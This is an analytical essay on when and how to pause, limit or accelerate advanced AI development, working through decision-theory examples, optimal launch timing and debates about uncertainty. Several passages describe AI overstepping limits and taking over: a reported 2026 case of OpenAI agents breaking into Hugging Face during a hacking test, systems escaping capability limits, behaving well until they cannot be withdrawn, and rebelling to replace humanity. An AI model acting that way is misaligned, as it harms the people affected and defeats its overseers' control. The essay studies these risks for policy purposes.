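| Limits on AI's intelligence, raised in steps | Speed, and any benefits above the current limit | Companies prove their safeguards and regulators raise the limit |
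| Narrow systems only | General assistants and most automated research | Companies return to general systems |
| Non-agentic systems | AI that carries out long tasks by itself | Someone adds software that acts on the system's answers |

An October 2025 statement signed by many experts called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The ban could in principle be lifted, but it is hard to imagine scientists reaching a consensus about a system that nobody may build. It could also end suddenly if a group broke it. If hardware kept improving in the meantime, that group could move much faster than anyone can today, and McAleese expects more groups to be able to try.

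OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Such limits give up less than a ban and are easier to reverse, because each step should produce evidence about the next. But that evidence is useful only if the dangers appear gradually, since a system just above a limit could escape even if one just below it behaved well.

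Narrow systems do one kind of work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. If they could provide most of the cures people hope to get from superintelligence, the safe path might be worth considerably more than 60. At 80, for example, the break-even risk would fall from 40% to 20%. Narrow systems could still be dangerous, since one that helps design medicines might also help design a pathogen. Returning to general systems would be easy if companies kept their staff and computers.

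Non-agentic systems answer questions but have no goals of their own and take no actions in the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed one, called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate the probability that a claim is true. Such a system could still speed up research, though people would have to carry out the work it suggested. But someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and connecting its answers to software that acts on them, so the path stays safe only if everyone with access refrains from doing this.

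A safe path can be too easy to leave, as with non-agentic systems, or too hard to leave, as with a pause that becomes permanent. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" promised to fight any attempt to pause forever, because he wants AI to help end death and disease. Alexander finds it depressing to imagine that nobody ever builds advanced AI and humanity dies of something else in a century or two.

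Permanent stagnation may be a catastrophe too. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. If future generations count, never developing advanced technology could lose almost all the value at stake, as in the earlier comparison of a million-year future with a billion-year one. The loss would be much smaller if only people alive now count.

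The value of a ban depends heavily on how likely people are to lift it. Suppose they would lift it only after reducing the risk of superintelligence to 10%, so that going ahead is then worth 90. If a permanent ban is worth 60, a ban beats the risky path's 71 when the chance of its being lifted is above 37%. If a permanent ban means stagnation worth only 20, that chance has to be above 73%. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore reasonably disagree about a ban because one of them doubts that any government would end it.

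## Is it better to wait, and for how long?

Instead of choosing a path today, society could wait, learn more, and then take whichever path looks better. Suppose research in the running example would reveal which of the three models is true. Society would then take the risky path under the low and middle models, where it is worth 98 and 80, and the safe path, worth 60, under the high model. The average is 79.3, compared with 71 for taking the risky path now. The value of information, which is how much learning first improves the expected result of a choice, is therefore 8.3 units.

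If the delay destroys a fraction *d* of the eventual value, waiting is worth 79.3 × (1 − *d*), which is more than 71 as long as *d* is below about 10.5%. How many years that allows depends on which losses count. Someone who can expect to live another 40 years has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year, so for her the wait can last about four and a half years. If the only loss that counts is a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction, the wait can last 111 years.

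Real research is rarely so conclusive. Suppose a test for whether the high model is true gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a positive result, the estimated risk is 47%, which is above the break-even risk of 40%, so society should take the safe path. After a negative result, it is 17%, so society should take the risky path. The average value with the test is 73.8, and the test is worth waiting for only if the delay reduces that value by less than 3.8%. A test that is right 60% of the time would be useless here, because the estimated risk would be only 34% even after a positive result, so society would take the risky path either way. Research that only separated the low model from the middle one would also be useless, because it couldn't change the choice either.

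### Keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice should have to meet a higher standard. Arrow and Fisher considered a wild area that people could develop now or later but couldn't restore afterwards. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value that a plain comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and it exists even for people who aren't risk-averse.

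In the running example, someone who ignored the chance to learn would expect to take the risky path later, and would value waiting at 71 before subtracting the loss from delay. Someone who took that chance into account would value waiting at 79.3. The difference of 8.3 is the quasi-option value. It equals the value of information here because the knowledge is useful only to a society that hasn't yet committed. If society could leave the risky path without loss at any time before the danger arrived, it could take that path now and learn along the way, and waiting would not have this advantage.

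Delay can also be irreversible, because people die during it and a temporary halt can become permanent. Bostrom compares the risk of a permanent halt to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each group of them may have its own good reasons to postpone it.

Arrow and Fisher's argument also holds only if the information arrives while people wait. That is plausible for a valley, which ecologists can study without building on it, but much of the evidence about a new technology may come only from using it.

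### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that speeds up growth in many sectors but might be misused, assuming that society learns about the danger over time. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Firms will not do this by themselves if they bear only part of the damage. Regulation that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough.

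Their most surprising result is that society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly if it is improving faster. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A simple example, which is not theirs, shows why. Suppose that using an AI in one sector this year brings a benefit of 1, but there is a 20% chance that the AI is harmful and the sector can't give it up. In that case, the damage next year would be three times the AI's productivity at that time. If productivity grows from 1 to 1.5, the expected damage is 0.2 × 3 × 1.5 = 0.9, slightly less than the benefit, so early adoption is worthwhile. If productivity doubles, the expected damage is 1.2, and the sector should wait to find out whether the AI is harmful.

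Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn mainly from real use, adopting AI faster reveals its harms sooner, when governments can still respond. The argument for faster adoption is stronger if people can withdraw the AI afterwards. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper by its journal, Economic Policy, gives the replacement of workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess before deployment. In a draft, Gans (2024) adds that doubt about future rules can discourage innovation. He cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

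In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A guest article in Business & Finance the following year found no discernible pause.

Gans's argument suits harms that appear gradually. If AI puts people out of work, statisticians can measure it and governments can respond. But a system able to take over might behave well until nobody could withdraw it, so his argument supports releasing today's systems quickly much more than it supports launching a superintelligence.

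In the running example, a trial that reveals which model is true is worth running only if it carries less than about 44% of the full risk, whatever that risk turns out to be. If the trial carries a tenth of the full risk, society expects 97.8, 78.4 and 56.1 units under the three models, or 77.4 on average, which is better than committing now. If it carries half, the average falls to 69.8 and society should skip the trial.

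### A rule for how long to wait

Waiting can also make the risky path safer, if people use the time for safety research. Suppose there is a background hazard of *m* a year before launch, and the risk at launch, *p*, falls at a rate *k* a year. An extra year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about *k* × *p*. It also costs a fraction *m* of the chance that already exists, or *m* × (1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile until these are equal, which happens when

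*p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*).

Society should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. If the risk starts at *p*₀, the wait is log(*p*₀/*p*)/*k* years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses this reasoning to find the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving.

Suppose the risk is 30% today and falls by 10% a year. Under the rule, a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying would launch when the risk reaches 0.025/0.125 = 20%, after about 4 years. Someone concerned only about extinction, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, would wait until it reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, after about 34 years. Their preferred launch dates would be about 30 years apart even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

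| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if *m* is 2.5% (individual death) | Wait if *m* is 0.1% (extinction) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 119 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 34 years |
| 50% | 3.7 years | 10 years |

If safety research is very slow, the first person should launch immediately, because she would probably die before the research helped her, while the second should wait more than a century.

A compromise sacrifices less than you might expect from these dates. The next table gives the chance of reaching a successful launch when the risk starts at 30% and falls by 10% a year.

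| Wait | Chance that a person alive today reaches it | Chance that humanity reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 4 years | 72% | 80% |
| 11 years | 68% | 89% |
| 34 years | 42% | 96% |

Waiting 11 years instead of 4 leaves the individual four percentage points worse off and humanity nine points better off. Someone who gives even moderate weight to future generations should therefore wait considerably longer than would be best for her alone.

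Binder points out that governments may also use a higher *m* than humanity should, because they care about their own survival. If a government fears nuclear attack and puts its yearly risk of destruction at 1%, the rule lets it launch at a risk of 9%. Publishing a new safety technique could then backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch immediately instead of waiting about three years, during which other countries might have persuaded it to wait longer.

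### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. It opens by comparing 40 years of life with 1,400. The 40 is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30), and the 1,400 corresponds to a yearly death rate of about 0.07%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise from 97% to 98.6%.

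These figures compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show that launching now is best. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching today is far better for present people than never launching, but waiting 9.4 years is better still. The table gives some of the waiting times Bostrom finds best.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
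| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is great and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, most people now alive would die waiting. The longest wait in the full set of results is 58 years, for an initial risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year. Bostrom wrongly gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A reader who programmed the model found that it should be about 31 years, and Bostrom's formula confirms this.

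He then adds three refinements, one after another. The first discounts the future by 3% a year. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life before it. The third assumes that people are risk-averse about the length and quality of their lives. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best waits are as follows.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
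| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| People also risk-averse | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting has a bigger effect than the table suggests. For someone who must choose between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk is 97% if a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as next year. Discounting lowers it to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. Including the doubling of quality raises it to about 72%.

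Even in the risk-averse version, the best time to launch comes while the danger is still great. If the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, the chance that everyone will die is still about 21% at launch. If the risk falls by 50% a year, that chance is about 4%.

The model overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With *m* at 0.8%, the rule above gives a launch risk of about 7% and a wait of 14 years, instead of 20% and 4 years. The true answer is somewhat shorter than 14 years because death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, but most of them are unlikely to die in the next few years.

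People's interests also conflict, which averages don't show. With the risk at 30% and falling by 10% a year, someone with ten years to live should want an immediate launch, since she could accept a risk of 50% under the rule. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about seven years. Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to gain most from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier. The best date becomes later if living past about 70 adds little value. He rejects that view, partly because people may be tired of old age rather than of life. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two thirds would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health.

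### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on it. Afterwards they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems. In his first scenario the risk falls at 70% a year for about three and a half months, at 25% for the next year, at 5% for five years, and at 2% after that.

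In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 5% when the system first exists, 1.3 years if it is 20%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each pause ends exactly when he assumes that progress slows down. Under the rule, with a yearly death rate of 2.5%, the acceptable launch risk is about 8% while the risk is falling at 25% a year, but rises to 33% when progress drops to 5% a year. The actual risk by then is about 10%, so launching is better than waiting longer. The case for a pause of months or a few years therefore depends heavily on his guesses about how long the fast progress will last, which nobody has measured.

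The answer also depends on counting only people now alive. In the same scenario, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, someone trying to avoid extinction should pause for about 33 years, because even progress of 2% a year is worth waiting for.

Bostrom finds that people alive today would often benefit from speeding up the stage before the system is built, if that were possible. Suppose the system is five years away and safety research meanwhile lowers the risk by 5% a year. With an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which is 3.7 years earlier than launching with no acceleration and no pause. With an initial risk of 80%, the best plan is not to hurry, and to pause for 2.2 years after the system arrives. His general advice is to reach the system quickly and then take time before launching it.

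This plan is dangerous if the pause never happens. Developers who hurry towards the system and then can't pause will have given up years of preparation for nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals, which limits how long it could pause alone.

The best length for a pause also depends on how the death rate changes during it. If nearly general AI doubled the death rate, for example by helping people make weapons, the best pause at a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. If death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before launch, and people discounted the future only slightly, the best pause at a 50% risk would be almost 15 years.

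### Letting tests decide

A fixed pause is the same length whether the system is safe or dangerous. In Bostrom's last model, the new system's risk is unknown and could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. Developers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another 20%, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. After each result, they update their beliefs and decide whether to launch or keep working. In the first scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system started with a risk of 1%, and 8.9 years if it started at 99%.

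| First scenario | Average wait | Average risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed pause, no tests | 3.9 years | 22.9% |
| Best policy with tests | 5.1 years | 20.6% |

Testing can lead to less caution. In his second scenario, where progress stays faster for longer, tests bring the average launch forward by about two years and slightly raise the average risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off, because most of the time saved is on systems that pass the tests.

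The overall gains from testing are small, at most 3.6% across Bostrom's eight scenarios, compared with almost 12% for perfect knowledge in the running example. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and notes that researchers could also learn from real tests what to fix. But tests have no value if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

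### Objections to counting only present people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of what people want. They care about their descendants and humanity's future, and few would accept a sizeable chance of everyone dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that a warning about the limits of Bostrom's paper will stop policymakers from treating it as advice.

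When readers made similar criticisms, Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible morality, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Both points are reasonable, but as one critic pointed out, governments may care less about future people without being indifferent to whether there are any.

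One reader added a small concern for the future to Bostrom's model. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for present people is eight months away, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they should wait 11 years, and could still expect to live for about 1,000. This is a stronger objection than rejecting the person-affecting view, because it applies even to people who mostly accept that view.

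Another reader asked why the model compares superintelligence only with ordinary life and death. Narrower AI or ordinary research might also extend life. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of full general intelligence might speed it up. The second point seems to favour waiting, since people alive today would gain some of the benefits before taking the risk. Bostrom admits that a life-extension breakthrough without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, but he never estimates how likely one is.

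The model also omits outcomes worse than death. One critic feared that the people who control a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else forever. If this could realistically happen, the break-even risk is lower than any of the figures above, just as it fell from 40% to 20% in the running example when catastrophe was worth −100.

### Does waiting reduce the risk?

All these waiting times are based on the assumption that people use the time well. Sceptics reply that a delay doesn't guarantee useful safety research, and that researchers achieved little in the years before about 2020, when they had no general-purpose AI systems to study. They think researchers would again achieve little if AI development stopped at today's systems.

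Doubts about safety research weaken the selfish case for waiting much more than the case based on humanity's survival. If a 30% risk is equally likely to fall by 10% a year or not at all, then under the rule a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying should launch at once. If the fall were certain, that person should wait 4 years. Someone concerned only about extinction should still plan to wait about 29 years, instead of 34. Both would do better to check after a year or two whether the risk was falling.

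In Bostrom's model, each year of waiting shortens the remaining wait by a year if research reduces the risk as planned. A reader of his paper thought that a society rerunning the model each year might always find the same reasons to wait and never launch, but this would happen only if the research had failed.

The value of waiting also depends on when the pause comes. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could advance, would tentatively choose an international pause in two years over one now. But he supports work that brings a pause closer, and accepts that arguing about the exact date could make any pause less likely. A late pause lets researchers study more capable systems, but governments would have to arrange it when those systems were most valuable. Governments should therefore negotiate the terms early, even if they don't intend to pause until later.

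### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, mostly after their systems misbehaved. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it halted training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. This pause had no fixed end, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

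Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. The pause it announced in November was different because it postponed, by at least six weeks, a more capable system that did not yet exist. Both pauses were mainly meant to strengthen safeguards. That should reduce the danger from the next model, but it is not the same as finding out whether the low or the high estimate of catastrophe is right.

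These pauses do little harm. At a yearly death rate of 2.5%, a person has about a 0.3% chance of dying during a six-week pause. If the launch risk is 29% and falls by 10% a year, the pause lowers that risk by about a third of a percentage point, so it is only just worthwhile for her. If the risk instead falls at the 70% yearly rate that Bostrom assumes for the first months after the system exists, the pause lowers it by almost four points.

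Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, calls for a much longer delay of "an extra year or two". It proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. With a 29% risk that falls by 10% a year, two extra years would raise the chance that someone alive today reaches a successful launch from 71% to about 72.5%, and humanity's chance to about 76%. If the two years came after the system existed, they would cover all of the fast progress in Bostrom's first scenario, and that progress cuts the risk nearly in half.

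## Do wide error bars make steering pointless?

Steering means acting now to change the probabilities of large future outcomes, for example by pausing AI development, paying for safety research or agreeing limits with rivals. Some people think the uncertainty is too great for steering to be worthwhile. They may believe that nobody can predict what AI will do, that estimates of its risk are too poor to justify costly policies, that only near-term effects are predictable, or that we can't tell whether our actions will help or harm. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

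### Going ahead because nobody can predict

The best-known case for going ahead is *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) by Tyler Cowen, the economist who put the second-Earth game to Bankman-Fried. Cowen points out that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody foresaw what they would bring. Printing made the scientific revolution possible and may also have contributed to the religious wars of the seventeenth century, yet he thinks anyone replaying history would still want it. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including those in which AI kills everyone. He also warns that people who keep discussing such scenarios will talk themselves into pessimism, because it is much easier to imagine destruction than how a changed society would hold together.

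Cowen's best argument is that society will face radical uncertainty whatever happens with AI, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. A passenger would refuse to board a plane if she had no idea whether it could land, but Cowen replies that staying at home isn't safe either, so society may as well get something in return for the risk. He still supports some steering, including work on alignment, and has funded some of that work.

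In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. The mayor in Ord's example made the same mistake about dates by ignoring a volcano because the experts weren't sure it would erupt.

Alexander looks for a stronger version of the argument and tests each one on an imaginary alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. In one version, Cowen may mean that hardly anything ever threatens to kill humanity, so we should expect AI not to. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and people can choose whichever base rate they like for AI. An optimist can cite a hundred major inventions that didn't kill everyone, while a pessimist can cite about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor.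 Deciding which comparison is better is as hard as deciding whether AI threatens humanity.

Perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one item on a long list of possible outcomes. The aliens might also be scientists or missionaries, or they might have died long ago. But dividing the harmless outcomes more finely would lengthen the list without making the ship any safer. Disastrous scenarios that are each unlikely can also add up to a large risk. If thirty of them each have a 1% chance, and no two can happen together, the chance of disaster is 30%.

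A last possibility is that a danger's probability should be treated as zero until someone proves the danger exists. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic who announced there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. When he wrote this, he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he thought things would probably go well. He objects that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, and that the right policy would be very different in each case.

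Alexander adds that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same problem as counting aliens. If we know nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, permanently enslave everyone or do neither, each gets a 50% chance, and the total is 150%. Even if we accept the rule, agnosticism gives Cowen little help. At a risk of 50%, the risky path in the running example is worth 50 and the safe path 60, so someone who followed the rule should choose the safe path.

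Cowen's point about the alternative could reverse this. If the safe path had more than a one-in-six chance of ending in catastrophe, it would be worth less than 50. But someone has to estimate that chance. Cowen also predicts that the benefits of AI will considerably outweigh the harm, that international cooperation won't happen and that waiting would let China take the lead. These forecasts may be right, but a radical agnostic can't consistently rely on them.

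### Which way does uncertainty pull?

Uncertainty can make a forecast more optimistic or more pessimistic, depending on where the forecast starts. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, contrasts aviation with programming. Planes usually land safely, and a crash normally requires several independent failures. A new computer program usually doesn't work the first time, and fixing one bug often leaves another that also crashes it. Failure is the default when people try something new, such as a prototype rocket, and when a competent adversary tries to break the system. Building an AI more capable than people might involve both novelty and a competent adversary.

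Doubts about our understanding should make us more worried when success is the default, but they offer little comfort when failure is. A security engineer who thinks her company's software is insecure will not feel better if somebody tells her that she doesn't fully understand it. Langosco describes someone whose model of AI development gives a 99% chance of disaster. She accepts that the model is probably wrong, but thinks most of its mistakes would make matters worse. She lowers her estimate to about 90% because she can think of specific ways things might go unexpectedly well, such as strict regulation or faster safety research than she expected.

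A commenter replied that catastrophe also requires several steps. People have to build a highly capable AI, and it has to rebel, win, and then kill or enslave everyone. For the overall probability to reach 90%, each step needs a probability of about 97% given the ones before it. Langosco accepted the arithmetic but thought that an AI far more capable than humanity would almost certainly win if it rebelled. The commenter found winning the least plausible step, so they were now arguing about that step rather than about uncertainty in general.

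Langosco also claims that a 90% risk of catastrophe is not much harder to justify than a 30% risk. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 430 to reach 30%, and by only another 21 to reach 90%. This is a fair answer to people who accept 30% but call 90% absurd. But a factor of 21 is still a lot of evidence, enough that it would move the running example from below the break-even risk to far above it.

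In climate science, whether greater uncertainty favors caution can be worked out mathematically. *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) examines how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It keeps the average estimate at 3°C and increases the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 0.5°C to 2.5°C. The chance of more than 5°C of warming rises from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2°C also rises, from about 1% to 42.5%, which seems an equally good reason to worry less.

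Wide error bars don't make steering pointless. Damage grows faster than warming, so uncertainty about warming raises the expected damage. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. Warming of exactly 3°C then causes 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 1°C or 5°C causes (1 + 25)/2 = 13 on average. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex curve, one that gets steeper as it rises. For squared damage, the average is the square of the mean warming plus the variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the mean stays at 3°C, raising the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C therefore raises expected damage from 9.25 to 15.25. With a damage curve that Nordhaus has used, the same change would raise it from about 1.9% to 4% of world output.

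If engineers knew that the sea would rise by half a metre, they could keep the risk of flooding the same by raising sea walls by half a metre. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, they need to raise the walls by about a metre, according to Lewandowsky and colleagues.

The result depends on the average staying the same. Research that widened the range of possible warming but lowered its average could reduce expected damage. It also depends on the shape of the curve. In the running example, value falls in a straight line as the risk rises, so a wider range around the same mean changes nothing. This limits another claim by Lewandowsky and colleagues, that disagreement among experts makes high risks of dangerous warming more likely. Disagreement also makes low risks more likely, and the average risk stays the same.

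If damage stops growing at some point, wider uncertainty can even reduce the expected harm. Suppose warming of less than 4°C does no harm and anything above that is a catastrophe. With a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of catastrophe is as follows.

| Best estimate of warming | Standard deviation 0.5°C | Standard deviation 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 2% | 31% |
| 5°C | 98% | 69% |

Extra uncertainty raises the danger for someone who expected to be safe and lowers it for someone who expected disaster, which is Langosco's point about defaults expressed in numbers. Extinction resembles this case because, setting aside endless suffering, nothing can be worse for the people involved than everyone dying. The same mathematics can also favour the risky path, because if the benefits of AI grow faster than its abilities, more uncertainty about those abilities raises the expected benefit.

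### Estimates too weak for costly policies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that researchers and companies may find forecasts of extinction useful, but they object to governments relying on them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, especially if the burden falls mainly on some of them, as it would if the government banned companies from releasing AI models openly. The government can't give that justification if the forecaster can't explain where the number came from.

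Forecasters can sometimes rely on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. There are no comparable records for AI, since we can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. Forecasters can also use a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how impacts become less frequent as their energy increases, so they can estimate how often a civilisation-threatening one will occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics.

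That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

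We can't tell from track records which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and a rival who knows it too but never reports less than 1%. The rival overstates one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher, and under another, about a trillion. By their formula, detecting a rival who never went below 10% would still take roughly 10,000 forecasts under the first, more sensitive method.

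They suspect the published figures are too high. People who think AI is terrifyingly powerful are more likely to join the field, and some scoring methods punish a forecaster without limit for giving zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure within a wide range therefore does best to report a high figure, identified in a note as the mean of the range. But Howard showed that the mean is the right number for someone making a single choice, so this part of the supposed bias isn't a fault.

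Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across the range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They would reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the danger. One of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high.

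Looking for policies that work under many assumptions is sensible, and robust decision making has the same aim. But if a policy must be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible, the most optimistic estimate alone can rule it out. Suppose the earlier safety programme, which removes a tenth of the risk in the running example, gives up half a unit of value. Its net gain is 6 units under the high model and 1.5 under the middle one, but it loses 0.3 under the low one. That small loss makes it fail the test, even though its average gain across the three models is 2.4 units.

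Their argument about legitimacy is stronger. People should be able to see why a government is limiting what they may do, and a number that nobody can explain isn't a reason. But a government that allows a dangerous technology also imposes a risk of death on people who could reasonably object. Companies and the people they endanger therefore have competing claims to a justification. The argument is a stronger objection to a ban that would be justified at a 10% risk but not at 1% than to modest precautions that would be worth taking at either figure.

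### The level of a risk and the effect of an action

Another reader of the essay pointed out that, however wide the error bars are, a government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the probability of disaster, not the probability itself. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts and compare it with the risk after an attempt to deflect it. For AI, it isn't clear what "if nobody acts" would mean, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

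Steering can make sense even when the probabilities are very uncertain. Suppose society is going to take the risky path in the running example, and a measure would cut the risk by one percentage point whichever model is true. The risk would fall from 2% to 1%, from 20% to 19%, or from 65% to 64%. Each point is worth one unit, so the measure gains one unit in every case. Someone with no idea which model is right should want the measure as long as its drawbacks add up to less than one unit.

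Many measures remove a fraction of the risk instead of a fixed number of percentage points, so the gain depends on how high the risk is. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth about 0.03 units at the lower end of the tournament experts' middle range and 1.2 at the upper end. Disagreement about the level of risk can therefore affect how much people should give up for safety, but it doesn't make a helpful measure harmful.

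Uncertainty about the effect of an action does much more damage. Suppose a policy has a 55% chance of cutting the average risk by three points, from 29% to 26%, and a 45% chance of raising it by three, to 32%. Its expected gain is

0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 3 = 0.3 units,

a tenth of what it would be if the policy were sure to work. If the policy costs half a unit, it is worthwhile only if its chance of helping is above about 58%.

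Well-meant policies can easily backfire in this way. A pause may give safety researchers time, or it may hand the lead to a less careful company. A new safety technique may lower the risk or, as in Binder's model, lead a frightened government to launch sooner. In such cases, finding out what works can be much more valuable than acting at once. If research could show in advance whether the policy would help, society would adopt it only if it did, and the expected gain would be 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 units instead of 0.3.

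### Letting near-term benefits decide

Matthew Barnett accepts that people can steer but thinks they should base their choices on the near future. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) observes that experts with plenty of data disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. Nobody would accept a devastating war because someone calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years, and he thinks we should judge AI policy the same way. In his view, the effects we can predict with some confidence are faster medical progress and greater prosperity for people alive today, and these favour acceleration.

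Longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, reply that most effects of a policy fade or become impossible to trace, but extinction is permanent. If humanity dies out, we can know that nobody will be there in a million years without predicting anything else about that time. Barnett answers that this argument works for an asteroid, which would leave a nearly lifeless planet, but not for AI. An AI that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own and might spread through the universe. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be terrible for the eight billion people killed but would not leave the universe empty.

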